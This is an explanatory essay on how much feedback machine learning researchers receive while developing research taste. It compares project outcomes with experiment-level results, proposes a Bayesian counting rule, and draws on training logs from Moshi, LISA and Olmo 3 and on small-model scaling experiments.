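# How Much Feedback Machine Learning Researchers Get While They Develop Research Taste

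## What research taste is and what counts as feedback on it

Research taste is the judgement a researcher uses to make decisions that have no known right answer, such as which question to spend the next six months on, how to interpret an ambiguous result, which odd measurement to check again, and when to abandon an approach that almost works. The phrase is common in machine learning, where researchers use it to explain why some people get much further than others with similar technical skill and equipment.

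Some definitions of research taste are broader than others. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. *Two rules for good research taste*, by a machine learning researcher, includes the choice of papers to read and daily questions such as what to measure and when to give up. The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* is broader still and includes all the skills that determine how much a researcher learns from an average experiment, from thinking of the experiment to analysing it. The broader the definition, the more feedback there is to count. Researchers get little feedback on their choice of problems, because it takes months to see how a problem turns out, but they may get feedback on the design of their experiments several times in a week.

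Modest differences in judgement can lead to large differences in results. If a project succeeds only when the researcher gets five decisions right, someone who gets each decision right 90% of the time succeeds at 59% of such projects (0.9 to the fifth power), while someone who gets each right 70% of the time succeeds at 17%.

### Training runs, pretraining and reward

Most current machine learning uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training a network means changing those numbers step by step so that it does better on some measure. A training run is the process of training a network once with fixed settings, such as the size of the network, the data and the size of each adjustment. It is the smallest experiment included when counting feedback. A small run can finish in minutes, and a very large one can use thousands of chips for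 months.

A language model is a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model practises prediction on an enormous body of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that the main attractions of pretraining are that there is a lot of data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to use.

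Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes whatever led to good scores more likely. Sutskever told Patel that a model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it submits a solution, and that the one score at the end is then used as the signal for every step. On a long task, the model learns nothing from this simple form of training until the attempt is over. A value function gives earlier feedback by estimating, during the attempt, how well it is going. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, without finishing the game, that something went wrong.

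Researchers work on long projects that get a verdict at the end, and much of the argument over taste is about whether they get any sign of how well they are doing before then. They rarely get a reward in the strict sense, which is a score for what they did, but they do get feedback, which is broader. An item of feedback is one observation that could change a researcher's later choices by showing how good a choice was. It could be a surprising plot, a colleague's doubt, or the news that a rival group tried the same idea and dropped it.

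### Choosing projects and choosing experiments

Project-level taste is the part of taste used to choose problems and directions, and feedback on it takes months or years. *Two rules for good research taste* gives an example. Its author started his PhD when, by his account, only one algorithm, PILCO, had succeeded in the branch of reinforcement learning where a program learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. PILCO succeeded because it estimated how uncertain its own predictions were, so Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods built around such estimates, looked like the field to master. He spent years mastering it and understood only at the end why, in his view, it would never work. PILCO turned out to be something of a one-off. Other researchers would dispute his verdict on the field, but he still needed years to learn whether a decision he had made for a sensible reason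 was a good one.

A project outcome is what a researcher eventually learns about whether a whole project was worth doing. Outcomes come late, so people try to judge projects before they begin. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) argues that judging proposals is a core research skill because some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of time.

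Experiment-level taste is skill at choosing and interpreting single experiments, and feedback on it takes minutes to days. For example, a researcher might train a small language model with a new method and find that it predicts text slightly better than a model trained with the standard method. The gap is small enough to be luck, since runs that differ only in their random starting values also give slightly different results. The researcher can repeat both runs with new starting values, which takes a day, or accept the gain as real and move on to a larger model. If the researcher repeats the runs and the gap disappears, it is clear by the following evening that checking was a good decision.

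The same person makes both kinds of decision, often in the same afternoon. It is an open question whether practice at the fast kind makes someone better at the slow kind, and a good part of the feedback count depends on the answer.

### The few-dozen picture

Olah argues that taste is hard to develop because finding out whether a research idea is any good means carrying it out, which often takes months. A researcher therefore gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste in a year.

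Some mentors express the same worry by comparing a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network. It needs many varied examples to improve, but research supplies few. They add that researchers improve quickly at designing experiments and reading plots because they soon learn whether their judgement was right. Choosing a research direction takes longer to learn, however talented the researcher, because feedback may take a year or more to arrive. These mentors therefore advise beginners to expect their strategic judgement to lag and to rely on an experienced person's judgement in the meantime.

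A researcher who has spent ten years in machine learning, counting from the start of a PhD, and completed three projects a year has seen 30 project outcomes. The ten years and the three projects a year are both assumptions. Three is one reading of Olah's "few"; two a year would give 20 outcomes and five would give 50, so "a few dozen" describes the whole range. If each outcome were only a yes or no, 30 of them would carry at most 30 bits of information, about as much as six random letters. It would be remarkable if a person could build good judgement about an entire field from that alone.

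### The opposing picture

The researcher also got feedback besides the 30 outcomes. Each project contained experiments, often many, and each experiment could show the researcher that an expectation was wrong. An advisor probably questioned the plan before the work started, colleagues raised objections at group meetings, and reviewers raised more at the end. The researcher could also learn more from an outcome than whether the idea worked. A researcher who wrote down beforehand why the idea should work can see afterwards which reasons failed, and a failed reason may rule out several future projects at once.

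Researchers can also get feedback from other people's projects. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, writes in his guide that researchers develop taste in problems over time as they watch which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (han811, 2021), a collection of passages from the same guide, includes the advice to join a group working on similar topics, so that researchers learn from other members' experience as well as their own. If the example researcher looked at just one paper every working day, at 250 working days a year, they would see 2,500 papers in ten years. The 30 projects they ran would then be a very small part of all the projects whose fate they had some chance to observe.

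Those who give the few-dozen figure don't dispute this. Olah presents most of his exercises as ways to get substitute feedback on more ideas, faster. In one, a researcher lists ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and then they discuss the ratings they disagree on. In another, the researcher watches for publications that test an idea they once had. Olah estimates that someone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's work can settle some of the rest without the researcher having to test them. He also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. He says this feedback is generally of lower quality than what comes from carrying out an idea, but values it because there can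 be orders of magnitude more of it. The mentors who liken taste to an undertrained network recommend much the same substitutes, above all a good mentor and critical reading of papers.

Both pictures therefore include the same events, and the dispute is over how much the quick ones teach. Suppose the example researcher's ten years held 3,000 quick items of feedback besides the 30 project outcomes. If a quick item teaches a thousandth of what a project outcome teaches, together they add the equivalent of 3 outcomes, and the few-dozen picture still holds. At a hundredth, they add 30 and double the total. At a tenth, they add 300, and the researcher's own projects account for only a small share of the total. These rates are invented, and noise and overlap between items lower the true ones, but the total depends so much on the rate that a list of sources of feedback cannot settle the dispute.

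Some researchers would say that certain items of feedback do more harm than good. In a reply that Olah reprints, Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, judged in hindsight that most of his errors came from heeding criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everyone around him called useless or uninteresting. Another contributor, Sergey Gorbunov, advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, and acknowledged that this could apply to his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed do not get asked for advice. He added that many PhD students would struggle to set their own direction from the start. His reply weakens the case against such feedback but does not eliminate it. Elsewhere in the note, he warns that the people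 nearby probably shape a researcher's taste heavily, and if a whole group shares a mistaken preference, more critique from within the group will strengthen the mistake.

The amount of feedback matters beyond the study of careers because people cite human researchers as evidence on whether a learner can acquire research skill with little reward. Patel suggested to Sutskever that junior researchers pick up a way of thinking from mentors who talk with them and show them code, although nobody sets them a verifiable reward, meaning a score from an automatic or otherwise reliable check. Sutskever called people "a proof that it can be done", speaking of how quickly and robustly they learn in general. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes a related point about ordinary work, that people are valuable because an employer need not build a special training process for each small part of the job,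 such as telling a certain immune cell from similar cells on one laboratory's slides. How much these examples prove depends on how much feedback the people in them had. A researcher who acquired good taste from 30 outcomes would show that research judgement can be learned from very little feedback. If that researcher drew on thousands of useful observations, the example would be weaker evidence for this, though it would still show that most of the observations need not be scores. One participant in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that it is very hard to train a person on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, whereas an AI system could be trained that way.

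### A rule for counting

An observation counts as an item of feedback on taste if it concerns a choice the researcher made or could have made, shows something about how good that choice was, and reaches the person who can learn from it.

The condition about quality has an exact form in probability theory. Let *E* be the observation and *G* the statement that the choice was a good one. Then *E* reveals something if it is more likely, or less likely, when *G* is true than when *G* is false:

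P(*E* | *G*) ≠ P(*E* | not *G*)

Bayes' rule then shows how much the observation teaches. After the observation, the odds that the choice was good equal the prior odds multiplied by P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*). If this ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the researcher's opinion and doesn't count as feedback. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation still counts, though it teaches little.

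An observation counts as feedback only for the people it reaches, which excludes much of what happens in a field. When a project in another laboratory fails and nobody writes it up, only the people in that laboratory learn from it. One event can also count for several people. A failed experiment that a student describes at a group meeting is potential feedback for everyone in the room, whether or not they use it, because the definition requires only that an observation could change later choices. Four cases show how the rule works where the answer is less clear.

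A training run that crashes because the chip ran out of memory does not count as feedback on research taste. A short calculation would have given the right settings, so the researcher learns only about engineering. A crash does count if the numbers inside the network grew without limit under a new method, while the old method trains without trouble at the same settings. This is evidence that the new method is unstable, and it is an item of feedback at the experiment level. Many failures fall between these two because the researcher does not know the cause. Sutskever told Patel that someone who always trusts the data will sometimes be doing the correct thing and see it fail because of a bug they can't know about. He relies on a prior conviction about how things have to work when he decides whether to keep debugging. Under the rule, an unexplained failure counts because it is somewhat more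 likely if the idea is bad, but bugs make good ideas fail too, so the ratio is close to 1.

A rejected paper also counts as feedback, though people easily give it too much weight. If a conference rejects 90% of papers from badly chosen projects and 60% of papers from well-chosen ones, and the researcher thought a good and a bad choice equally likely, a rejection raises the probability that the choice was bad from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. These rates are made up, but any conference that turns away most submissions will reject many good projects, so a single rejection is only limited evidence of a bad choice. Reviewers also respond to the writing, the thoroughness of the experiments and the fashions of the year. A researcher who aims at their approval can drift away from good problems. In *Practicing AI research*, a researcher recalls that an early goal of collecting as many conference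 acceptances as possible, taken a bit too far, led to some incremental work in 2021. A rejection is therefore a form of critique, which is another person's judgement on an idea, plan, result or paper. The project outcome comes separately, perhaps years later, and may contradict the reviewers.

An advisor's frown at a proposed project is also critique. It bears on a choice and reaches the student at once, but it is unclear whether it reveals anything about the project's quality. Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, to score 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When two proposals addressed the same question, one researcher's initial preference between them matched another's 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the researchers had discussed their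 disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among preferences held with strong confidence.

An advisor's wordless frown resembles the first of those measurements, and a frown followed by a conversation is closer to the second. The comparison is imperfect. Proposals from one model on one question may differ less in quality than the ideas a student brings to an advisor, which would lower agreement. The raters also had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, less than many advisors have in their own fields. But two raters can agree and both be wrong. It is sensible to count the frown as feedback but give it little weight until the advisor explains it.

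Skimming a paper's title, summary and one figure usually doesn't count as feedback under the rule. If the reader has never considered the question and doesn't learn how the method performed, the paper adds to their knowledge but gives them no evidence about any research choice. Skimming does count when the paper tests an idea the reader once considered and dropped, and the figure shows that it worked. This is vicarious evidence, the term for what a researcher learns from other people's projects. Publication alone is weak evidence that a problem was worth choosing, since researchers tend to write up their successes and leave their failures unpublished. Better evidence can come much later. If the reader notices after five years that half the field builds on the paper, or that nobody has mentioned it since, that observation counts as a new item of feedback and bears directly on which problems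 were worth choosing.

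## Counting a researcher's own projects and experiments

The example researcher's total of 30 project outcomes is based on an assumed rate of three projects a year. Most finished machine learning projects end in a paper, so publication records can help check that rate, but the evidence they provide is limited.

### Projects per year

*On the shoulders of students?* (2011), a study of what PhD students contribute to research, repeats Nettles and Millett's remark that evidence of students' productivity during the doctorate "is not abundant". The earlier studies it reviews are small or concern other fields. Anwar followed 54 people who graduated in information science from American universities in 1995, and Lee sampled students of analytical chemistry, experimental psychology and American literature, so neither gives a rate for machine learning.

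Totals for the whole field are easier to find. *Position* (2025), an essay on the strain that growth puts on AI conferences, reports 21,400 AI papers for 2024 and projects more than 65,000 for 2030. These totals don't give a rate per person. If each 2024 paper had five authors, there would be 107,000 places on author lists, which is about two papers each for 50,000 people or one each for 100,000. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), which covers computer science as a whole, says that growth in the number of authors can keep paper totals rising fast while hiding changes in how much each person produces. The growth in total papers is therefore no reason to raise the assumed three.

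Counting papers is also an inaccurate way to count projects. A co-author who joined late to run one comparison gains a paper but had little part in choosing the problem. Paper counts also miss abandoned projects. Someone who drops a project after four months knows why they stopped, so they have learned something about their choice. They have learned less than they would have by finishing, because they don't know what two more months would have produced.

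A higher rate does not guarantee better judgement either. *Impact and Productivity of PhD Graduates of Computer Science/Engineering Departments* (2017), which covers 15 Greek departments, reports no evident correlation between how much graduates published and how much impact their work had, and the same was true of their supervisors. If finishing projects were a very good way to learn taste, one might expect people who had finished more of them to choose better ones. This is a weak test, because people who publish a lot may also put less work into each paper, which could offset any gain in impact from better judgement.

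So three projects a year remains an assumption. The low figure is two, and the high figure is five if that includes one or two projects the researcher gave up.

### What a finished project reveals, and when

A researcher learns the outcome of a project in stages. The first news is usually a benchmark result, a score on a standard test, which is available as soon as the last run finishes. It shows whether the method works, but a good score can leave open whether the project was worth doing. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) describe a project that used neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. It set a new record for English-to-German translation, scoring 29.7 on the usual scale, 0.1 above the previous record. They estimate that the search cost at least $150,000 in rented computing. Researchers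 could reasonably disagree about whether the project was a success or a warning.

Some months later, a conference accepts or rejects the paper. This decision can be misleading. *Position* mentions the rejection of Mamba, a network design that many other researchers went on to use.

Adoption by other researchers is the last feedback to arrive and the most direct evidence of whether a problem was well chosen. It can mislead too, since a famous laboratory or well-written code can spread a mediocre idea, but the delay is a larger problem. Suppose it takes three years after a project ends to see whether anyone built on it. At three projects a year, a student finishing a five-year PhD would have completed 15 projects and would know the full outcome of six. After ten years, the researcher would know the full outcome of 21 out of 30. Students therefore have to make their early choices, which they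 most need to get right, with almost no evidence of this kind.

### Ideas nobody tried

A researcher sees outcomes only for the ideas they pursue. Olah estimates that they leave tens or hundreds of ideas untried for each one they pursue. Missing those outcomes hinders the development of research taste more than the small sample does.

Suppose the example researcher had 300 ideas in ten years, tried 30 of them and found that 12 worked out, a success rate of 40%. Whether that reflects good taste depends on the 270 ideas left in the notebook. If 27 of them would have worked, the rate among rejected ideas was 10%, and the researcher was four times as likely to succeed with a chosen idea as with a rejected one. If 108 would have worked, the rate among rejected ideas was also 40%, and drawing lots would have done as well. In symbols, the value of the researcher's judgement is the ratio

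P(idea works | researcher chose it) / P(idea works | researcher rejected it)

The 30 outcomes give an estimate of the top half but no information about the bottom half. The researcher would have the same track record in both cases and might feel equally confident.

Experiments give researchers more frequent feedback than projects do. The feedback is also more complete, because trying the alternatives takes little time and computing power. A researcher who can't decide between four settings can train the network with all four, and so see the results of three options they would otherwise have turned down. Hardly anyone has the resources to run four research programmes side by side to find out which was the best choice.

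### The Moshi run logs

Laboratories seldom publish how many experiments a project took, but an unusually full record exists for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that can hold a spoken conversation in real time. Kyutai, the non-profit laboratory in Paris that built Moshi, gave its training logs to outside researchers who wanted to measure the environmental impact. Their paper, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026), counts 3,534 training runs over nine months. The full number was higher, because the count omits runs for Helium, the text-only language model on which Moshi is built. Kyutai supplied only total computing figures for Helium.

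The runs varied greatly in size. Researchers measure them in GPU-time, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by how long they work, so three hours on eight processors is one GPU-day. In the Moshi logs, 42% of the runs took less than one GPU-day. Most of these were for debugging, fine-tuning (the last and lightest stage of training), or the component that converts sound into units the model can process. The largest 13% of runs used 89% of the computing, and 19 runs of more than three GPU-years each used 30%. Hardly any runs were close to the average of about 33 GPU-days.

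Designing the system and tuning its settings, including work on directions that Kyutai later dropped, took 71% of the computing. Training the final versions took less than 4%. Failed runs took 10% and debugging took 3.9%. The remaining 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it contributed.

López-Rauhut and colleagues count 1,472 failed runs, also 42% of the total. This is a different group from the 42% that took under one GPU-day, though the two must overlap a good deal, since Kyutai cancelled most failing runs quickly. Only 80 runs, about 2%, were ablations, but 13 of them took more than a GPU-year, compared with four of the 1,472 failed runs.

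Failed runs are hard to count as feedback on taste because the logs group bugs and mistyped settings with inadequate designs. Excluding all the failures leaves 2,062 runs, some of them for debugging, while including them all would count typing errors as feedback on research decisions. Each ablation probably provides more feedback than a typical run, because ablations are among the few experiments run solely to evaluate an earlier decision. Kyutai ran most of its ablations after training the final Moshi model, so the results could inform only the team's later work.

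Researchers can also see how a run is going before it ends. Kyutai's researchers tested their models at intervals during training, and these checks, which included producing samples for people to judge, took 10% of the computing. The run is a better unit to count than the check, because two checks an hour apart on the same run give a researcher nearly the same information, and counting each one would multiply the total many times over.

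The number of runs per person depends on the size of the team. When Moshi launched in July 2024, Kyutai (2024) announced that a team of eight had developed it in six months, and said the whole laboratory had a dozen members. The paper on Moshi also has eight authors. The logs cover nine months rather than six, perhaps because they continue past the launch and include ablations for the paper. The 3,534 runs over nine months average 393 a month. That is 49 per person per month for a team of eight, or a little over two every working day, and 33 for a dozen people. Without the failed runs, the monthly figures are 29 and 19 per person.

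These rates treat each run as belonging to one person, but the team shared its runs. If everyone looked at every result, each person saw 393 runs a month. Someone who launched 20 runs overnight could just as easily have looked carefully at only the best two. Only the researchers could say which results they read and thought about, because the logs just record what the computers did.

One laboratory cannot represent the field either. Kyutai was new and privately funded, and it trained Moshi on a cluster with about a thousand advanced processors. López-Rauhut and colleagues say that their figures do not carry over directly to other projects. They also found that novelty made a large difference within the Moshi project. Developing the main speech model took about 40 times as much computing in total as its final training, while Helium, a fairly standard language model, took 6.5 times as much.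 A researcher who works on more standard models may need far fewer experiments for each finished model.

### Other records of development work

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a similar account of Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used, or 82.2%, excluding the generation of artificial training data. In an earlier study that Morrison also led, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), development took about half of the computing. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since a model that goes only through pretraining needs one major cycle of experiments and Olmo 3 needed at least six. They also cite Denain and Wu's estimate, based on financial disclosures, that development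 and experimentation take 77% to 90% of research computing at three large AI companies.

Some of these percentages can be roughly converted into numbers of runs. One stage of Olmo 3's training used pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Development took 97.1% of the computing for that stage, or 33 times as much as the final runs. If a development run used as much computing as a final one on average, the team made 33 development runs for each final run, or 330 if it used a tenth as much. For pretraining, development took only 68.5% of the computing, about twice as much as the final runs, but the number of attempts could still be very large because researchers often test pretraining ideas on much smaller models.

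The size of development runs varies between projects. In the 2025 study, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters accounted for about 70% of the development cost, and the runs were also concentrated at those sizes. Moshi's early phases included many short runs on a few processors. Estimating the number of experiments from an electricity bill would therefore also require knowing how the laboratory usually runs them.

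Large numbers of runs are not new. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of a 2018 project to develop LISA, a model that analyses a sentence's grammar and works out who did what to whom. Over 172 days, the project ran 4,789 jobs, each a launch of the training program. The shortest crashed after three minutes, the longest ran for nine days, and the average was 52 hours. The project averaged 28 jobs a day, more than twice Moshi's rate of 13, though LISA was a far smaller model. It still needed a substantial budget, because it kept about 60 processors working around the clock for six months.

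For researchers with little computing power, the hardware limits how many experiments they can run. One processor running nonstop works 8,760 hours a year, enough for 168 jobs of LISA's average length. At 60% use, the rate López-Rauhut and colleagues assume for data-centre hardware, it would complete about 100. A student might train smaller networks and finish ten experiments in an afternoon, so 100 a year is a floor for people who use their one processor steadily on long jobs. This figure is not a measurement of academic practice.

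### Runs, sweeps and questions

LISA's 4,789 jobs belonged to 123 grid searches, an average of 39 jobs per search. In a grid search, the researcher lists several values for each setting and a program trains the network once for every combination. The project therefore supplied nearly 5,000 items of feedback in six months if each job counts as one item, or 123 if each search does.

Even 123 may be too high a count of the questions the LISA project answered. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new component improves a network. They train the network with and without it, at four settings each, using three random starting values for each setting. That makes 24 runs in two searches, one for each version of the network, to answer one question. If every question in the LISA project had needed two searches, the project would have answered about 61. Two searches per question is a guess, because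 the logs record settings but not the reason for each search.

A published paper is an even worse guide. Xin, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows*, tried to infer the amount of trial and error behind 105 applied papers from 2016. They define an iteration as one version of the whole procedure, run from start to finish, and assume that each iteration changes a single thing and that researchers tried each reported variant exactly once. Their estimate for a paper is the sum of three parts:

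- the number of ways the researchers processed the data
- the number of types of model, less one, plus the number of settings tuned, less one
- the number of measures used to evaluate the result, or the number of tables and figures if that is smaller

A paper with three processing steps, two types of model, four tuned settings, three measures and five tables would score 3 + (1 + 3) + 3, or 10 iterations. Xin and colleagues call this a minimum, since papers leave out most unsuccessful steps. The gap between ten or so reported changes and thousands of logged jobs exists partly because of those omissions and partly because a setting that a researcher tuned over 50 jobs counts only once.

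The choice of unit can also distort a failure rate. A common claim is that 90% of machine learning models never reach production, where they would be used in a real product. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers and concluded that the statistic is misguided. Engineers experiment constantly, so they create many versions of a model and put only the best few to use. A product team that trains ten versions and keeps one has a failure rate of 90% by version and zero by project. Research groups work the same way, so the 1,472 failed runs at Kyutai don't mean that its researchers had bad taste.

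The question is the most sensible of the three units for studying taste, because an observation counts as feedback when it bears on a choice somebody made. In a grid search, the researcher chose the grid and a program filled in the combinations. The engineers in the interviews made a similar distinction. They described using judgement to pick the next experiment, and had reservations about running jobs just to keep the processors busy.

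Counting answered questions misses some of what researchers learn, though. Now and then a single run out of 39 behaves so strangely that it changes the direction of a project, but it isn't counted because it didn't answer a question anyone had asked. Researchers can also learn more from a sweep than they planned to. The one who tested the new component at four settings has learned whether it helps, and has probably noticed how easily the network becomes unstable when the setting is too high. It's therefore best to use the number of questions as the working figure and the number of runs as an upper limit.

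### Yearly figures for the example researcher

The table gives low, central and high figures for one year. It covers only the researcher's own share of the work and leaves out results that colleagues showed them.

| Items per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project outcomes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Training runs | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Training runs that did not fail | 58 | 232 | 1,160 |
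| Sweeps | 15 | 58 | 290 |
| Questions answered | 7 | 29 | 145 |

The project figures are assumptions. The low figure for runs comes from the single processor at 60% use. The central figure, 393 a year when rounded to whole runs, is Moshi's measured rate divided by its announced headcount of a dozen. The high figure assumes that five people shared the roughly 10,000 jobs LISA would run in a full year at its pace. The third row applies Moshi's 42% failure rate to all three cases, although a careful researcher with one processor may waste fewer runs than a team with a thousand.

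The last two rows assume four usable runs to a sweep and two sweeps to a question. These two assumptions are the least certain numbers in the table, and the results depend heavily on them. With 39 runs to a sweep, as in the LISA project, 2,000 runs a year would cover only 51 sweeps and answer about 26 questions, slightly fewer than the central researcher answers with a fifth of the runs. More computing produces more answers only if the researcher uses it for new questions, and a larger grid is often easier to launch.

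In the central case, a researcher answers about 290 questions and sees 30 project outcomes over ten years. The low case is 70 questions and 20 outcomes, and the high case is 1,450 questions and 50 outcomes. These totals are before any discount for overlapping questions, and they include answers that don't help the researcher choose a better project. The central case has nearly ten answers per project outcome, and most answers arrive within days of the decision to run the experiment.

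## Whether small experiments teach which projects to choose

The main objection to counting the answers a researcher gets from experiments is that they may not teach the researcher which projects to choose. Someone can run a thousand experiments and become very good at getting networks to train, yet be no better than a beginner at choosing a problem to spend the next six months on. If the objection is right, the central researcher's 290 answers improve only experiment-level taste, and the count for project-level taste stays at 30.

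### One project, result by result

A real project makes the objection easier to judge. Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. The original 2017 design put normalization after each block of computation (post-norm), and training was delicate. In 2018 Baevski and Auli moved it in front of each block (pre-norm). In a comparison the next year, pre-norm did better in most settings, but post-norm did better for machine translation with plentiful data. The dispute ended only in 2020, when Xiong and colleagues explained theoretically why pre-norm networks behave better at the start of training.

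In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount this history and try to recover the answer from small models. They used 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm training runs of models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters, each run with randomly chosen settings. By their figures, the 1,535 runs used about as much computing as four or five runs of a one-billion-parameter model. The table sorts the results by the decision they inform.

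| Result | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|
| Which learning rate, batch size and other settings suit each design at each size | Settings |
| Post-norm has fewer good settings, and larger networks improve this only slightly | Settings and method |
| Pre-norm makes better use of extra computing over the sizes tested | Method, and partly the problem |
| Networks that predict text equally well score about equally on other tests, whichever design they use | Problem |

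Most of the runs went into finding good settings. The last two results are evidence about whether the question was worth asking. If the two designs had performed alike at every size, a researcher would have learned that the placement of normalization hardly matters. If better text prediction had not improved scores elsewhere, the gain would have been of little use. But no run compares this question with others the same people could have studied. The central researcher would need almost four years to launch 1,535 runs, and would get perhaps two observations about the choice of problem from them.

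A result about method in one project can still help a researcher choose the next problem. Suppose a researcher is considering spending a year on a new training technique for very large post-norm networks. The finding that post-norm is hard to tune, and gets only slightly easier with size, is a good reason to reconsider. How many observations bear on project choice therefore depends on what the researcher considers doing later, and a count made when the project ends will miss some of them.

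### The credit problem

When a project fails, the researcher often does not know why. The idea may have been bad, or a bug or a poor choice of settings may have spoiled a good idea. The idea and the work may also both have been good, and the project may have failed because of an unlucky random start or a rival's earlier paper. Only a bad idea is a reason to choose differently next time. The credit problem is the difficulty of working out which decision led to a result. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when the only score comes at the end of a long attempt.

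Successful projects can also be misleading. A capable student can make a weak idea work through months of careful tuning, and the advisor who proposed it may conclude that the idea was strong.

Small experiments help researchers learn why an idea failed because they can rule out one cause at a time. A researcher who first reproduces a known result with the new code has reason to think the code works. Repeating a run with new random starting values shows how much the result depends on luck, and trying many settings shows whether the first ones caused the failure. If the idea still fails in the simplest case where it ought to work, the idea itself is the likely cause. A researcher can run these checks in the first weeks of a project. A year later, with a large system built on the idea, the same failure would have many more possible causes.

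Lourie and colleagues propose two checks of this kind. Close to the best settings, a network's error rises roughly with the square of the distance from them, plus some random noise, so the best scores from a random search should follow a predictable distribution. If they don't, the search has probably missed the best settings. Errors at different sizes should also fall on a smooth curve. When either pattern is missing, Lourie and colleagues suspect the settings, the model or the code. The checks don't identify which of the three is at fault, and the model may be the new idea itself, but a missing pattern gives the researcher a reason not to blame the idea yet.

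### When a small result carries over to a large model

The smooth curve is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. In its usual form,

*L*(*p*, *d*) = *E* + *A* / *p*^*a* + *B* / *d*^*b*

where *L* is the error in predicting text, *p* the number of parameters and *d* the amount of data. The researcher estimates the other five numbers from finished runs. *E* is the irreducible error, the floor that no amount of size or data would get below. If a law that someone has fitted to small models also holds for large ones, cheap experiments can inform expensive decisions.

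Many researchers doubt that experiments on small models can predict how larger ones will perform. A survey that Lourie and colleagues cite found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer. To find out why, Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make choices along the way, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. They then varied how many configurations, or complete choices of settings, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 configurations, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices that researchers argue about, such as how to count parameters, made little difference by comparison.

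Small models need such a wide search because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable error, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character measure how badly a model predicts text.) The number of settings that matter also falls as models grow. Lourie and colleagues call this the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, and estimate that it drops to about one. With *M* random runs, the expected gap between the best result found and the best possible shrinks in proportion to *M*^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes four times as many runs if γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many if γ is 1.

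The 7.9% figure can be used to estimate roughly how often a small search would mislead a researcher about a new idea. Suppose a good idea shows its advantage only if at least one configuration tried comes within 0.1 bits of the best, and a bad idea never shows one. Suppose also that the researcher initially considers the idea equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that *n* random configurations all miss is 0.921 to the power *n*, and Bayes' rule then gives the last column.

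| Configurations tried at 4 million parameters | Chance that at least one is near the best | Probability that the idea is good, after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 42% |
| 16 | 73% | 21% |
| 64 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A failure should barely change the researcher's mind after four configurations, but it is nearly conclusive after 64. The difference is smaller in practice, because experienced people start from settings that usually work instead of random ones, and because finding an advantage smaller than 0.1 bits would require a finer search. But experience with settings can also make the comparison unfair, because the whole field has spent years tuning the standard method, while the researcher tries only a few guesses for the new one.

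Results from small models can transfer to larger ones. A law fitted to models of 34 million parameters and below predicted the error of a model eight times larger than any of them. The smallest models train in under an hour on one processor, and by the study's figures, training 256 configurations at each of the four fitting sizes takes about a third of the computing needed to train a single billion-parameter model. But that is 1,024 runs, as many as the central researcher would do in two and a half years. That researcher is far more likely to draw a conclusion from a handful of settings, and a search that small can leave them confident in a wrong answer.

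The field as a whole has made this kind of mistake. According to Lourie and colleagues, an influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues held that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, so developers trained several early language models on too little data. This experimental finding misdirected some of the most expensive projects in machine learning until 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to factors such as tuning and parameter counting, which affect small models most.

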